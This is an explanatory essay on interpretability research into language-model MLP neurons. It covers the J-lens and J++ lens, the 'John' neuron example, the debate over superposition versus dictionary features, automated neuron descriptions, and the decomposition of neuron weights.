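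The J-lens also works better at some depths than at others. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, its readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the model. Before that they are noisy, and after it they show only the word the model is about to output. If the same lower limit applied to Llama-3.1-8B, the lens would work poorly in the first 12 of its 32 layers. That would leave a large gap in a method for labeling neurons, because those layers hold about 172,000 of the model's 458,752 neurons.

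A newer version of the J-lens may narrow the gap. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It came out of the same fellowship program as the neuron posts. They had noticed that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives and spoil the average. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also borrows a different rule for the backward pass from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens without other changes. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did.

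### What the "John" neuron adds

To read a neuron, a researcher applies the lens to its output vector $w$ instead of the whole residual stream. The lens is linear up to the normalization, which preserves sign, so reading $-w$ reverses the word list. The two ends of the list describe what the neuron's two poles add, so both matter. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the J-lens to directions of another kind and also reports both the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

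Neuron 2760 in layer 28, which promotes "John" for both John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, shows why the sign of the activation matters. In practice the neuron adds $-w$, so $w$ itself must point away from "John". Suppose, for illustration, that one unit of $w$ lowers the token's score by 0.5. An activation of −8 then changes the score by (−8) × (−0.5), or +4. Someone who read only the top of the list for $w$ would find words that the neuron pushes down whenever its gate is open, and would give it a label close to the opposite of the truth.

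Shone and Dunlap looked up the neuron's automated description in a 2024 collection by Choi and colleagues. Like the descriptions that much earlier work relied on, it is input-based, meaning it covers when the neuron activates, and it does not mention "John". This may be because the name is the answer to both questions, so the text that activates the neuron need not contain it. The two topics, password cracking and the authorship of the Gospels, also have little else in common.

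Whether a neuron with one output has one meaning depends on the test. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers use several tests for a "monosemantic" unit, including whether it fires on a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role, and that a unit can pass one and fail another. Neuron 2760 seems to pass the causal test and fail the input test. Its role is clear, but it responds to both the tool and the evangelist, which share a name by coincidence, so it is polysemantic in the ordinary sense.

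Whether to judge a neuron by its causal role or by the inputs that make it fire depends on the purpose. The causal role matters when explaining why the model wrote "John", and the neuron is a good unit for that. The inputs matter for an alarm meant to detect users asking about hacking, and an alarm based on this neuron would also go off for Bible study. In their safety experiments, Shone and Dunlap therefore select neurons both by what makes them fire and by what they contribute.

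The example is also fairly easy. Layer 28 is about nine tenths of the way through the model, so few layers remain to change a neuron's contribution before the model produces a word. In 2020, Geva and colleagues had already described neurons as promoting particular next tokens. The harder and newer part of the case concerns neurons in the middle of the model, where the argument relies more on the J-lens because later layers will rework the neurons' contributions many times.

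### Context-gated steering vectors

In ordinary steering, a researcher picks a vector $v$ and a strength $\alpha$ and changes the residual stream $r$ by

$$r \leftarrow r + \alpha\,v$$

usually at every position, whatever the text is about. A neuron does the same thing with its output vector, except that the strength comes from the text:

$$r \leftarrow r + h_j(x)\,w_j$$

Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector." Its activation $h_j(x)$ serves as the steering coefficient $\alpha$, and its gate and up readings set that coefficient at each token. Neuron 2760 steers towards "John" in contexts where "John" fits and otherwise has very little effect.

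The phrase also suggests that a researcher can use a neuron's two parts separately. They can monitor $h_j(x)$ as a detector and ignore the vector, or steer the model by adding $w_j$ at a constant strength, which bypasses the gate. Steering requires the right sign, because adding $w$ from neuron 2760 would make "John" less likely.

The same form also fits other units. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses it for neurons, single output channels of attention heads, and directions from factorized weight matrices. Each writes a fixed vector scaled by a number that depends on the input, and so does a transcoder feature. Calling a neuron a context-gated steering vector is therefore accurate but does not by itself favor neurons. The reason to favor them is that the model computes each neuron's activation separately with its own nonlinear function, whereas nothing in the original model computes a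 transcoder feature.

Gemma-2 applies a normalization step between the MLP layer and the residual stream, so *Every Ablation Is a Dose* includes that step's learned gains in each neuron's write vector. Anyone reading Gemma-2 neurons with a lens would have to do the same, because the step changes the neuron's column of the down projection before it reaches the stream.

### Agreement and conflict with the dictionary program

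Shone and Dunlap accept most of what dictionary researchers observed. They object to the conclusions.

| Premise of the dictionary program | Position of Shone and Dunlap |
|---|---|
| Concepts correspond to directions, and contributions add up | Rely on it, both for steering and for the J-lens |
| Neurons often fire on unrelated inputs | Accept |
| Such neurons therefore lack a single meaning | Reject, because what they add at any one time is usually one concept |
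| Descriptions of activating text often fit neurons badly | Accept, and read the output vector as well |
| Representations change from layer to layer | Mostly reject for the outputs of neurons |
| Facts involve many neurons | Accept |
| Nobody can read such facts neuron by neuron | Reject |
| Researchers need to train a second network to get usable units | Reject |

The table has no row for superposition because the posts' argument doesn't depend on whether it occurs. Shone and Dunlap mention superposition as the reason single neurons would be uninterpretable if the three observations were taken at face value, but they dispute that single neurons are uninterpretable. Some form of superposition is unavoidable, because the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B all write into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. That makes 112 output vectors for every dimension, so the vectors must overlap. Dictionary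 researchers would find this familiar. They and Shone and Dunlap disagree about whether the model's own vectors are good directions to use or better ones have to be learned.

Others go further. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1. Linsefors (2026) expects, in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not among its MLP neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. This view is consistent with the posts, but the measurements of what neurons add would still hold if MLP neurons did store features in superposition.

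In the row on layers, Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens to argue that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis across layers. This is in tension with Gurnee and colleagues' justification for the lens, which is that representations change between layers, so each layer needs its own matrix. The two claims can both be right if the changes are mild over most of the model's depth and larger near the ends. Much of the argument therefore depends on how close the basis is to fixed, since with an exactly fixed basis the logit lens would be enough.

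### Whether the J-lens is itself a dictionary

The J-lens has one direction per token, given by the rows of $W_U J_\ell$. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, which gives about 31 J-lens directions for every dimension of the residual stream. Hugging Face calls the set an "overcomplete dictionary", and Gurnee and colleagues treat it much like one. They define the "J-space" as all weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An SAE with ReLU activations likewise reconstructs a vector as a weighted sum of a few decoder vectors, with no negative weights. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* computes the J-lens decomposition with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a small set of J-lens vectors whose weighted sum approximates a given direction.

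So in form the answer is yes, but the vectors have a different origin. An SAE learns its directions, and someone then has to work out what each one means. J-lens directions are computed from the model's weights and a sample of text, and each one already corresponds to a known word. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the lens comes from the model's own linear approximation and is not fitted to a decoding objective.

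However, J-lens vectors capture little of what is in the residual stream. With about 25 vectors, the typical number active in the middle layers, they explain at most about 10 percent more of the variance than random directions do. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65 percent of the variance. The comparison is loose because the models differ and so does the number of active units, which averaged fewer than 300 per token in those SAEs. The J-lens can completely miss syntax, bookkeeping about tokens and anything else that the model does not hold ready to put into words.

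This would be fatal if Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to break up the MLP layer's output. They instead break it up into neurons, whose contributions add up to the output exactly, and use the lens to label them. A poor label doesn't change the neuron, but it can change what we conclude about it. When the lens is used to judge whether a neuron adds one concept or two, the judgment covers only the part of the output vector that single tokens can express. A neuron whose output vector combined "John" with some grammatical information could therefore pass as a plain "John" neuron. Returning to neurons thus replaces dependence on a learned set of features with a lighter dependence on the model's own vocabulary, which is still a chosen set of directions.

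Shone and Dunlap also say that neurons need "no additional training or labels". This is true of the neurons themselves, which exist as soon as the model does, but finding the right ones takes more work. Shone and Dunlap use a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. Getting the passages requires running the model over a large body of text, and getting the descriptions requires a language model to write one for each of several hundred thousand neurons. The lens needs its thousand prompts and the backward passes, once per model. Using a Claude agent also means relying on the judgment of a system far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter model under study.

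Most of this takes little compute compared with training a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors, for a model with only one layer. Dictionary features also need passages, descriptions and selection, so using neurons avoids the dictionary training but leaves about the same amount of interpretation work. Switching to the J++ lens would reintroduce a small amount of fitting, for the weights that combine its clusters.

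### The limits of the claim

The 1 percent figure is a rate among sampled cases, so it does not mean that 99 percent of neurons have a single meaning. It also covers only concepts that a neuron adds "at once." A neuron's activation has one sign at a time, so a neuron that added one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative would never add both at once.

In the open-weight models Shone and Dunlap tested, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering the models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap do not present neurons as the best tool for every job, or say that a single neuron or a few neurons hold a fact.

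The three objections were reasons to think that neurons could not work as units of analysis, so answering all of them would still leave open whether neurons or dictionary features work better. Someone could accept all three answers and still prefer a transcoder if its features predicted the model's behavior more accurately, or if explaining a given behavior took far fewer features than neurons.

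## Other researchers who returned to neurons

Several groups went back to neurons before Shone and Dunlap did. Some found that neurons worked well enough and took fewer resources than a dictionary. That finding doesn't depend on the view held by others, mainly at the startup Goodfire, that the field gave up on neurons by mistake and that superposition was never the reason they looked messy.

### Descriptions for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B

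The automated description that failed to mention "John" comes from the research lab Transluce. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described the two poles of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately. A neuron's two poles are often related. For example, one neuron's highest activations fall on phrases such as "east coast" and "Eastern Sierra", and its lowest on passages about Portland, Puget Sound and the Pacific Northwest.

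For each pole, Choi and colleagues collected the passages with the strongest activations from a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. They gave 10 to 20 of these passages, with the most active tokens highlighted, to a version of GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned to write descriptions. It wrote 25 candidates per pole, and they kept the best. The candidates' scores could vary widely. For one pole of a neuron in the last layer, a description about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while one listing word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

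As in OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2, a description scores well if a second model, the simulator, can use it to predict the neuron's activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations on 25 new passages, 20 that activate the neuron strongly and 5 random ones. Each neuron had 25 candidate descriptions for each of two poles, so covering the whole model meant scoring about 23 million descriptions, far too many for a large simulator. Choi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to serve as the simulator. The total cost was about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

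On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average. Those of a human expert, who could revise each description after seeing its score, scored 0.55. The simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, which might have favored the automated ones, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model that had no such training. The scores fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. All these scores are modest, since a correlation of 0.61 accounts for 37 percent of the variance in the activations, and one of 0.38 for 14 percent. Because most of the test passages came from the top of each neuron's range, the scores are also weak evidence of how well the descriptions fit weaker activations, on which the model's behavior sometimes depended.

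Average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again. The J-lens probably also works poorly until about layer 12, so anyone who combines these descriptions with J-lens readings, as Shone and Dunlap do, may have weak labels of both kinds for the neurons just before that layer.

Choi and colleagues chose neurons because the descriptions were useful without the expense of training SAEs. They did not argue that neurons are the right units, and they noted that the same method could describe SAE features. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and suggested superposition as a possible cause. They saw this as another reason to watch neurons, since a neuron that fires on unrelated text might explain a model's mistakes. Two of the team, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, later worked with Arora and colleagues on tracing circuits through neurons.

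### Cammarata's case against superposition

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire makes a much larger claim in his October 2026 essay. He now thinks that a network's own neurons are its interpretable parts and that researchers can study them directly. He is disputing conclusions he helped establish, since he co-wrote *Zoom In* and later started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to try to explain GPT-2's neurons.

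Cammarata starts with the car circuit in InceptionV1. *Zoom In* had interpreted the spread of the car signal over dog neurons as a way of storing it. Storage is useful only if something later retrieves what was stored, and Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. The car circuit was also the only one of its kind that the team published or that he ever saw, and he knows of none from anyone else. Likewise, the three Pythia neurons in the 2023 language-model evidence that together pick out "social security" are an example of storage only if a later part of the model reads their sum.

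Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost no neuron in the original network's last layer was interpretable. He kept the size and training data the same, but made the kind of architectural changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the new network, he finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret because the network had too few of them, a network of the same size should have had the same problem.

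He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version has one neuron that responds to many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network short of space would instead pack unrelated rare features together.

This is strong evidence about InceptionV1 but weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, whereas a language model has to store a vast number of facts, most of them irrelevant to any given text. Superposition should be most useful under those conditions.

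For language models, Cammarata relies on a different idea, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function during training and grows offshoots, which can grow offshoots of their own. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", which contains them, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic, because it fires on both a letter pair and a phrase without that pair, but both steps would make sense to someone who had watched it grow. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and saw that they too had spread from what they first detected to related things.

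Under superposition, a network puts two concepts on one neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one gives almost no clue to the other. Under recursive generalization, the concepts are related. To tell the two apart, a researcher could show a judge all but one of a neuron's uses and ask the judge to pick out the missing one from among the uses of randomly chosen neurons. This test would guard against the main weakness of recursive generalization, which is that people can think up a connection between almost any two topics once they know what they are. Training histories offer some protection, because the links appear in order, but a few well-chosen histories can't show how common the pattern is.

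Neither idea covers the mixing of features that Bricken and colleagues found in models without superposition, where having features share a neuron improved next-token prediction. Evidence against superposition therefore does not by itself show that each neuron represents a single feature.

### The 90 percent estimate

Cammarata's most quoted estimate, from preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, is that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. He estimates that another 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for other models, including some with trillions of parameters.

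He also warns against relying on the exact figure. It changes with the layer, with what the auditor counts as one thing (such as the same idiom in two languages), and above all with how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A *Titanic* neuron similarly responds to other voyages and steam engines. Errors in the tool can also make a neuron seem less specific than it is. The audit assigned the *Titanic* neuron some unrelated jobs, but most were cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata says he kept an overall number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

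He contrasts the estimate with the 2023 GPT-2 project, which by its most generous measure found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. But the two figures measure different things. In 2023 a description had to predict activations. The Qwen audit tests whether the things that activate a pole belong together, and a neuron can pass that test even if nobody can predict how strongly it will fire. The models and the explainers also improved between the two studies, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase comes from neurons being cleaner.

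According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. That seems fair for some of its reinterpretations of neurons. Cammarata now says that one neuron responds to both cats and cars because they share a V shape. This might explain why the network grouped them, but the images that Olah and colleagues generated for the neuron included details such as whiskers, which a plain V detector would not require. The criticism applies less well to the retrained InceptionV1, because Cammarata has put that network online for anyone to inspect.

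Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside leading models. His claim could be true even if the 90 percent estimate is right. Knowing that a neuron promotes "John" does not explain how the model identified John the Ripper as the subject of the question. A full explanation would have to cover how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together.

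Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells interpretability products, and its work is worth more if models are easy to read. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest makes independent checks more valuable, though it isn't evidence against Cammarata's results. Outsiders can run these checks because the Qwen models are open, and inneratom-ai has already checked Goodfire's figures on how few neurons a model needs.

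### Modes of a neuron

Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, replaced "one main job" with a count of the computational roles a neuron plays. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs in each layer and sends each token to a few of them. For each firing of a neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and how later neurons used its output. They called the resulting small circuit around the neuron a subcircuit. They then clustered the subcircuits by similarity. Each cluster is a mode, meaning one computational role.

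Two passages on different topics can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same effect in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had only a few important modes. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for "Tornado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

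Counting modes makes the result depend less on an observer's sense of what belongs together, but it still depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one mode. The "John" neuron would be a hard case because prompts about password cracking and about the Gospels presumably drive it through different earlier neurons, while its effect on the next word is the same. Clustering would produce two modes if it gave more weight to causes and one if it gave more weight to effects.

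Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. In the detection test, one of several tests of these descriptions, a judge model read the description and decided whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text, which is easy to rule out because it rarely resembles what the neuron responds to. Even 95 percent can be too low for finding rare events. If a neuron fires in 10 of 10,000 passages and the judge is wrong about 5 percent of passages of either kind, it would find nine or ten of the real cases but also flag about 500 passages in which the neuron doesn't fire.

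The simulation test measures whether a description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. Ablating the neuron makes the model's predictions worse. If a simulator can predict the neuron's activations from the description, substituting them for the real ones should undo some of the damage. The simulated activations undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone. For example, if ablation raised the model's loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be undone, the simulated activations would have lowered the loss by about 0.006. This is a better measure than the correlation that Choi and colleagues used, because errors count only to the extent that they affect the model.

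In the last test, a model wrote new text from the description, and this text made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. If the description only summarized the top passages, text written from it would be unlikely to beat all of them. However, a neuron with two roles could pass this test even if its description covered only one.

Most of this evidence concerns strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, and the simulation covers only high activations. In their tests, Bricken and colleagues framed the claim for dictionaries as one about a unit's whole range of activations. Whether the middle of the range can be ignored depends on how much worse the model performs without it, which Goodfire measured in only one model. None of these headline figures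 compares neurons with dictionary features, so they show that neurons can be described, but not that they are easier to describe than dictionary features.

The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is most useful when a model meets something unfamiliar, and asks how well descriptions hold up on gibberish, jailbreak attempts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works only on ordinary text may give a safety researcher little more information than the prompt does. The choice of text affects only the descriptions of neurons, but with dictionaries it also affects the features, because they too are derived from a sample of text.

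### What a defender of dictionaries could accept

Cammarata's claim differs from Shone and Dunlap's, though both sound like "neurons have one meaning". Cammarata says that the things that activate a pole usually belong together, and he offers a theory of how they came to share it. Shone and Dunlap say that what a neuron adds at any one time is usually a single concept, whatever activated it. A neuron that responded to ten unrelated topics and promoted the same word each time would be evidence against his claim but not theirs. Their percentages also have different denominators, since his 90 percent is a share of poles and their 1 percent is a share of sampled cases.

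| Claim | Made by | Could a defender of dictionaries accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons can have cheap, useful descriptions | Choi and colleagues | Yes, since the method also works for dictionary features |
| When they fire strongly, most neurons have one dominant role | Tigges and colleagues | Yes, while arguing that features have clearer ones |
| Neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once | Shone and Dunlap | Yes, though it removes one reason to prefer features |
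| Concepts share a neuron because they are related, and superposition is the wrong explanation | Cammarata | For InceptionV1, perhaps; for language models, not without giving up the program's main rationale |
| Researchers can study networks without first untangling them | Cammarata | No |

Dictionary researchers could accept more of this than the tone of the debate implies, partly because the features their own tools find are often single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, close to half of the transcoder features active at a time were essentially single neurons. By contrast, few dictionary features matched any one neuron in the early results, though those came from a one-layer model and from SAEs trained on the residual stream.

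The other half of the features changed when researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, and they did not match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. This makes it hard to maintain that a transcoder discovers the true parts of the layer. But many of these features represented interpretable concepts that no single neuron's output vector represents. Someone who wants a convenient description of the layer, not necessarily the only correct one, could reasonably want both the neurons and these extra features.

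The dispute over superposition is harder to settle by compromise. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic still assume that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context, and that dictionary learning addresses this. They add that even perfect features would have interference weights between them, because features communicate through the narrow residual stream. Neurons write to the same stream, so researchers who read the weights between neurons should expect such spurious links too.

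Linsefors takes a position between Cammarata's and Anthropic's. She argues that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. One of her arguments is that compression is much more necessary in the stream. Another draws on VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into components. Its results show fewer active components in the MLP than neurons, whereas one would expect more if the neurons were in superposition. She limits her claim to well-trained models near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

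If Linsefors is right, neurons and learned tools suit different parts of the model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, similarly predicted that no single tool will work for every part of the model. He considers MLPs already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need a learned method for the residual stream and another way of breaking down attention.

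## Whether a neuron carries one meaning at a time

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added several unrelated concepts at once in only about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. If this happened often, any short label for what a neuron adds would mislead, and learned features would have a clear advantage. Earlier findings of polysemantic neurons do not directly contradict the 1 percent figure, because most of them concern what makes neurons fire rather than what they add.

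### Three properties under one name

The word "polysemantic" covers only what makes a neuron fire, as in the AI Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Someone who asks whether a neuron has one meaning could be asking about any of three properties:

| Property | A neuron that lacks it | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| It fires on one kind of input | The "John" neuron, which fires on password cracking and on the Gospels | Most of the work behind dictionaries |
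| It adds one concept on a given occasion | A neuron that adds "John" and "carbon" together | Shone and Dunlap |
| It has the same meaning on every occasion | A neuron that adds French words when its activation is positive and names of metals when it is negative | Tigges and colleagues, in part, by counting modes |

The dictionary program gave outputs some attention. In the 2023 study of a one-layer model, Claude used explanations of neurons to judge which tokens each neuron promoted, and did little better than chance. But a neuron passes that test only if the same explanation fits both its inputs and its outputs. The "John" neuron would probably fail, even though what it adds is clear. Low scores therefore don't show that neurons add mixtures.

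The second and third properties are harder to separate than they look. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so the neuron cannot add "Paris" in one sentence and "sonata" in another unless the vector contains both. The sign can change, and so can the part of the vector that noticeably affects the prediction. Suppose a neuron raises the scores of both words by 2. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so both words become about 7.4 times as likely relative to words the neuron doesn't affect. In a sentence about France, "Paris" might start at 20 percent and "sonata" at 0.001 percent. The neuron would then raise "Paris" to 65 percent but "sonata" to only 0.003 percent. In a concert review, "sonata" could get the large increase instead.

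This neuron adds one concept in each sentence if we judge it by its effects, but two every time if we judge it by its output vector. Shone and Dunlap describe their finding both as a fact about what neurons add to the residual stream and as a fact about what they contribute to the model's output. The two descriptions lead to different counts for a neuron like this one, and much of the disagreement with other researchers is about which count matters.

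### How much the 1 percent figure rules out

The result would be surprising if models relied heavily on superposition in their MLP layers. Suppose three neurons each add one unit of "security" and one unit of a different unrelated concept. Together they add three units of "security" and only one of each unrelated concept, so later layers can pick out the right word. Each neuron alone, however, is an even mixture of two concepts. If models stored most of their knowledge this way, an audit that could detect both concepts in each neuron would find mixtures nearly everywhere.

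The figure is also fairly robust to ordinary mistakes in judging whether two concepts are related. If a judge missed four out of every five mixtures, a measured rate of 1 percent would mean a true rate of 5 percent, and 95 percent of cases would still be unmixed. It would be more serious if the method never revealed the second concept in some kinds of mixture, because even a perfect judge would miss all of them.

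How a rate among cases translates into a rate among neurons depends on which neurons fire. All neurons might add a mixture 1 percent of the time, or 1 percent of neurons might always do so. Because output vectors are fixed, the truth is probably closer to the second. That would make about 4,600 mixed neurons in Llama-3.1-8B if every neuron counted equally. If researchers instead sampled from all the times any neuron fired, and mixed neurons fired a tenth as often as the rest, 1 percent of firings would correspond to about 9 percent of neurons. For explaining a typical answer, the rate among firings is the more useful one. For an auditor searching for rare behavior, it could be too reassuring, since the neurons that matter may hardly ever fire on ordinary text. (testingthewaters raised the same worry about descriptions of what makes neurons fire.)

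Relatedness is also a matter of degree. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the single word "shark" in one of Anthropic's experiments, the J-lens listed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Most people would call that one concept, though a strict judge might separate submarines from animals. The judge must also decide how strong a second concept has to be to count. An output vector that is nine parts "John" and one part "carbon" is technically a mixture, but a researcher could safely label it "John".

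### What the J-lens can miss

The J-lens reads output vectors as single tokens, so it can merge concepts that share a token. A neuron that adds "Mercury" for both the planet and the metal would appear to add one concept. The lens can also miss a concept that takes several tokens to name.

The J-lens can also miss grammar that the model uses without being ready to name. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model the same passage with two different questions. One asked for the next word, which had to fit the past tense, and the other asked when the events took place. The model's next word fit the tense in both cases, but "past" appeared in the J-lens readout only with the second question.

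The J-lens misses much of a model's representation of a concept. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activations when someone asked it to talk about a concept, then subtracted the average activations for 100 other concepts. A few J-lens directions could typically reconstruct only 6 to 7 percent of the remaining vector's variance.

But the small part mattered most when the model had to name something. The researchers told the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then tried to replace its choice with another item. When they swapped only the parts of the two concept vectors that the J-lens can detect, the new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. When they swapped everything else in the vectors, scaled to the same size, it did so in 5 percent. Swapping the J-lens directions themselves worked in 88 percent. These results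 are good support for using the lens to study which word a neuron promotes, but weak support for using it to study everything the neuron adds, because the model could still parse its input and write fluently with this content suppressed.

Another measurement in the same work is less favorable to neurons. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next MLP layer and measured how large an output each produced, compared with random directions of the same length. In the middle of the model, J-lens directions produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. The output vector of a typical neuron in the preceding layer produced an output only about as large as a random direction did, at every depth. The most word-like SAE features also produced large outputs, in some layers larger than those of the J-lens directions. This suggests that an SAE can find directions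 closer to the ones the model uses than either neurons or the J-lens's single-word directions are.

This doesn't show that neurons add mixtures. Later layers receive the sum of many neurons' outputs, and a direction that gets a weak response alone could have a large effect when combined with others. The test also ignores context, and Gurnee and colleagues treat it as a first approximation. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the words the lens finds in a neuron's output vector make up most of what is there. The measurements all come from Claude models, a single closed family, as Elie points out in *J-space, open models*, so the percentages may differ in Llama-3.1-8B.

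A neuron with no clear reading still gets a list of top words, because sorting the scores of about 128,000 tokens always puts some word first, even for a random vector. Many lists may mean nothing in roughly the first third of the layers, where J-lens readings are noisy. An audit could count such a list as a mixture, because its words are unrelated, or exclude it as unreadable. A rate of 1 percent is much stronger evidence if the unreadable neurons stay in the sample.

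Shone and Dunlap's best answer to these worries is that they also switched neurons off. Ablation removes everything a neuron adds, whether or not the J-lens can map it to words. If a neuron looks like a "John" neuron and switching it off makes "John" less likely, the label has passed a causal test. How well this guards against hidden mixtures depends on what the researcher measures afterwards. Checking only the score for "John" confirms the first concept but can't reveal a second. The researcher could find a second concept, if it mattered in that context, by checking a wide range of words and the activations of later neurons. Repeating the audit with the J++ lens, whose code Ayonrinde and Lindsey have released, would also help.

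### Mixtures inside the output vector

Researchers who take a neuron's weights apart get a messier picture. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split each weight vector into "vocabulary channels", directions that each favor a small set of tokens. Their method, ROTATE, runs no text through the model. It begins with a weight vector $w$ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $U$ to give every token a score. It then measures how far a few extreme scores dominate the list, using a statistic called kurtosis:

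$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

Here $z$ is the list of scores, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation. ROTATE looks for a direction $v$ whose scores have high kurtosis but which still points roughly the same way as $w$, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

It then hides the tokens that stood out most and repeats the search, so that each round finds different ones. After 50 rounds, the channels together rebuild the direction of the original vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

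Avrahamy and colleagues tried this on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it. They first split each neuron's gate vector, which helps determine when the neuron fires, into channels. For each text that strongly activated a neuron, they then removed the channel that best matched the text. The neuron's activation on that text dropped towards zero, while removing other channels left it almost unchanged. This is strong evidence that many neurons respond to separate kinds of input through separate parts of their weights, and Shone and Dunlap accept it.

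The disagreement is about output vectors. Avrahamy and colleagues write that output channels "all contribute simultaneously when the neuron fires". To check that the channels are separate, they inserted a neuron's output vector into a prompt, in the position of a word to be copied, so that the model would put the vector into words. When they removed one channel and repeated the test, the words belonging to that channel became 87 to 90 percent less frequent. Removing a different channel instead made those same words 14 to 24 percent more frequent on average, though this varied widely between channels.

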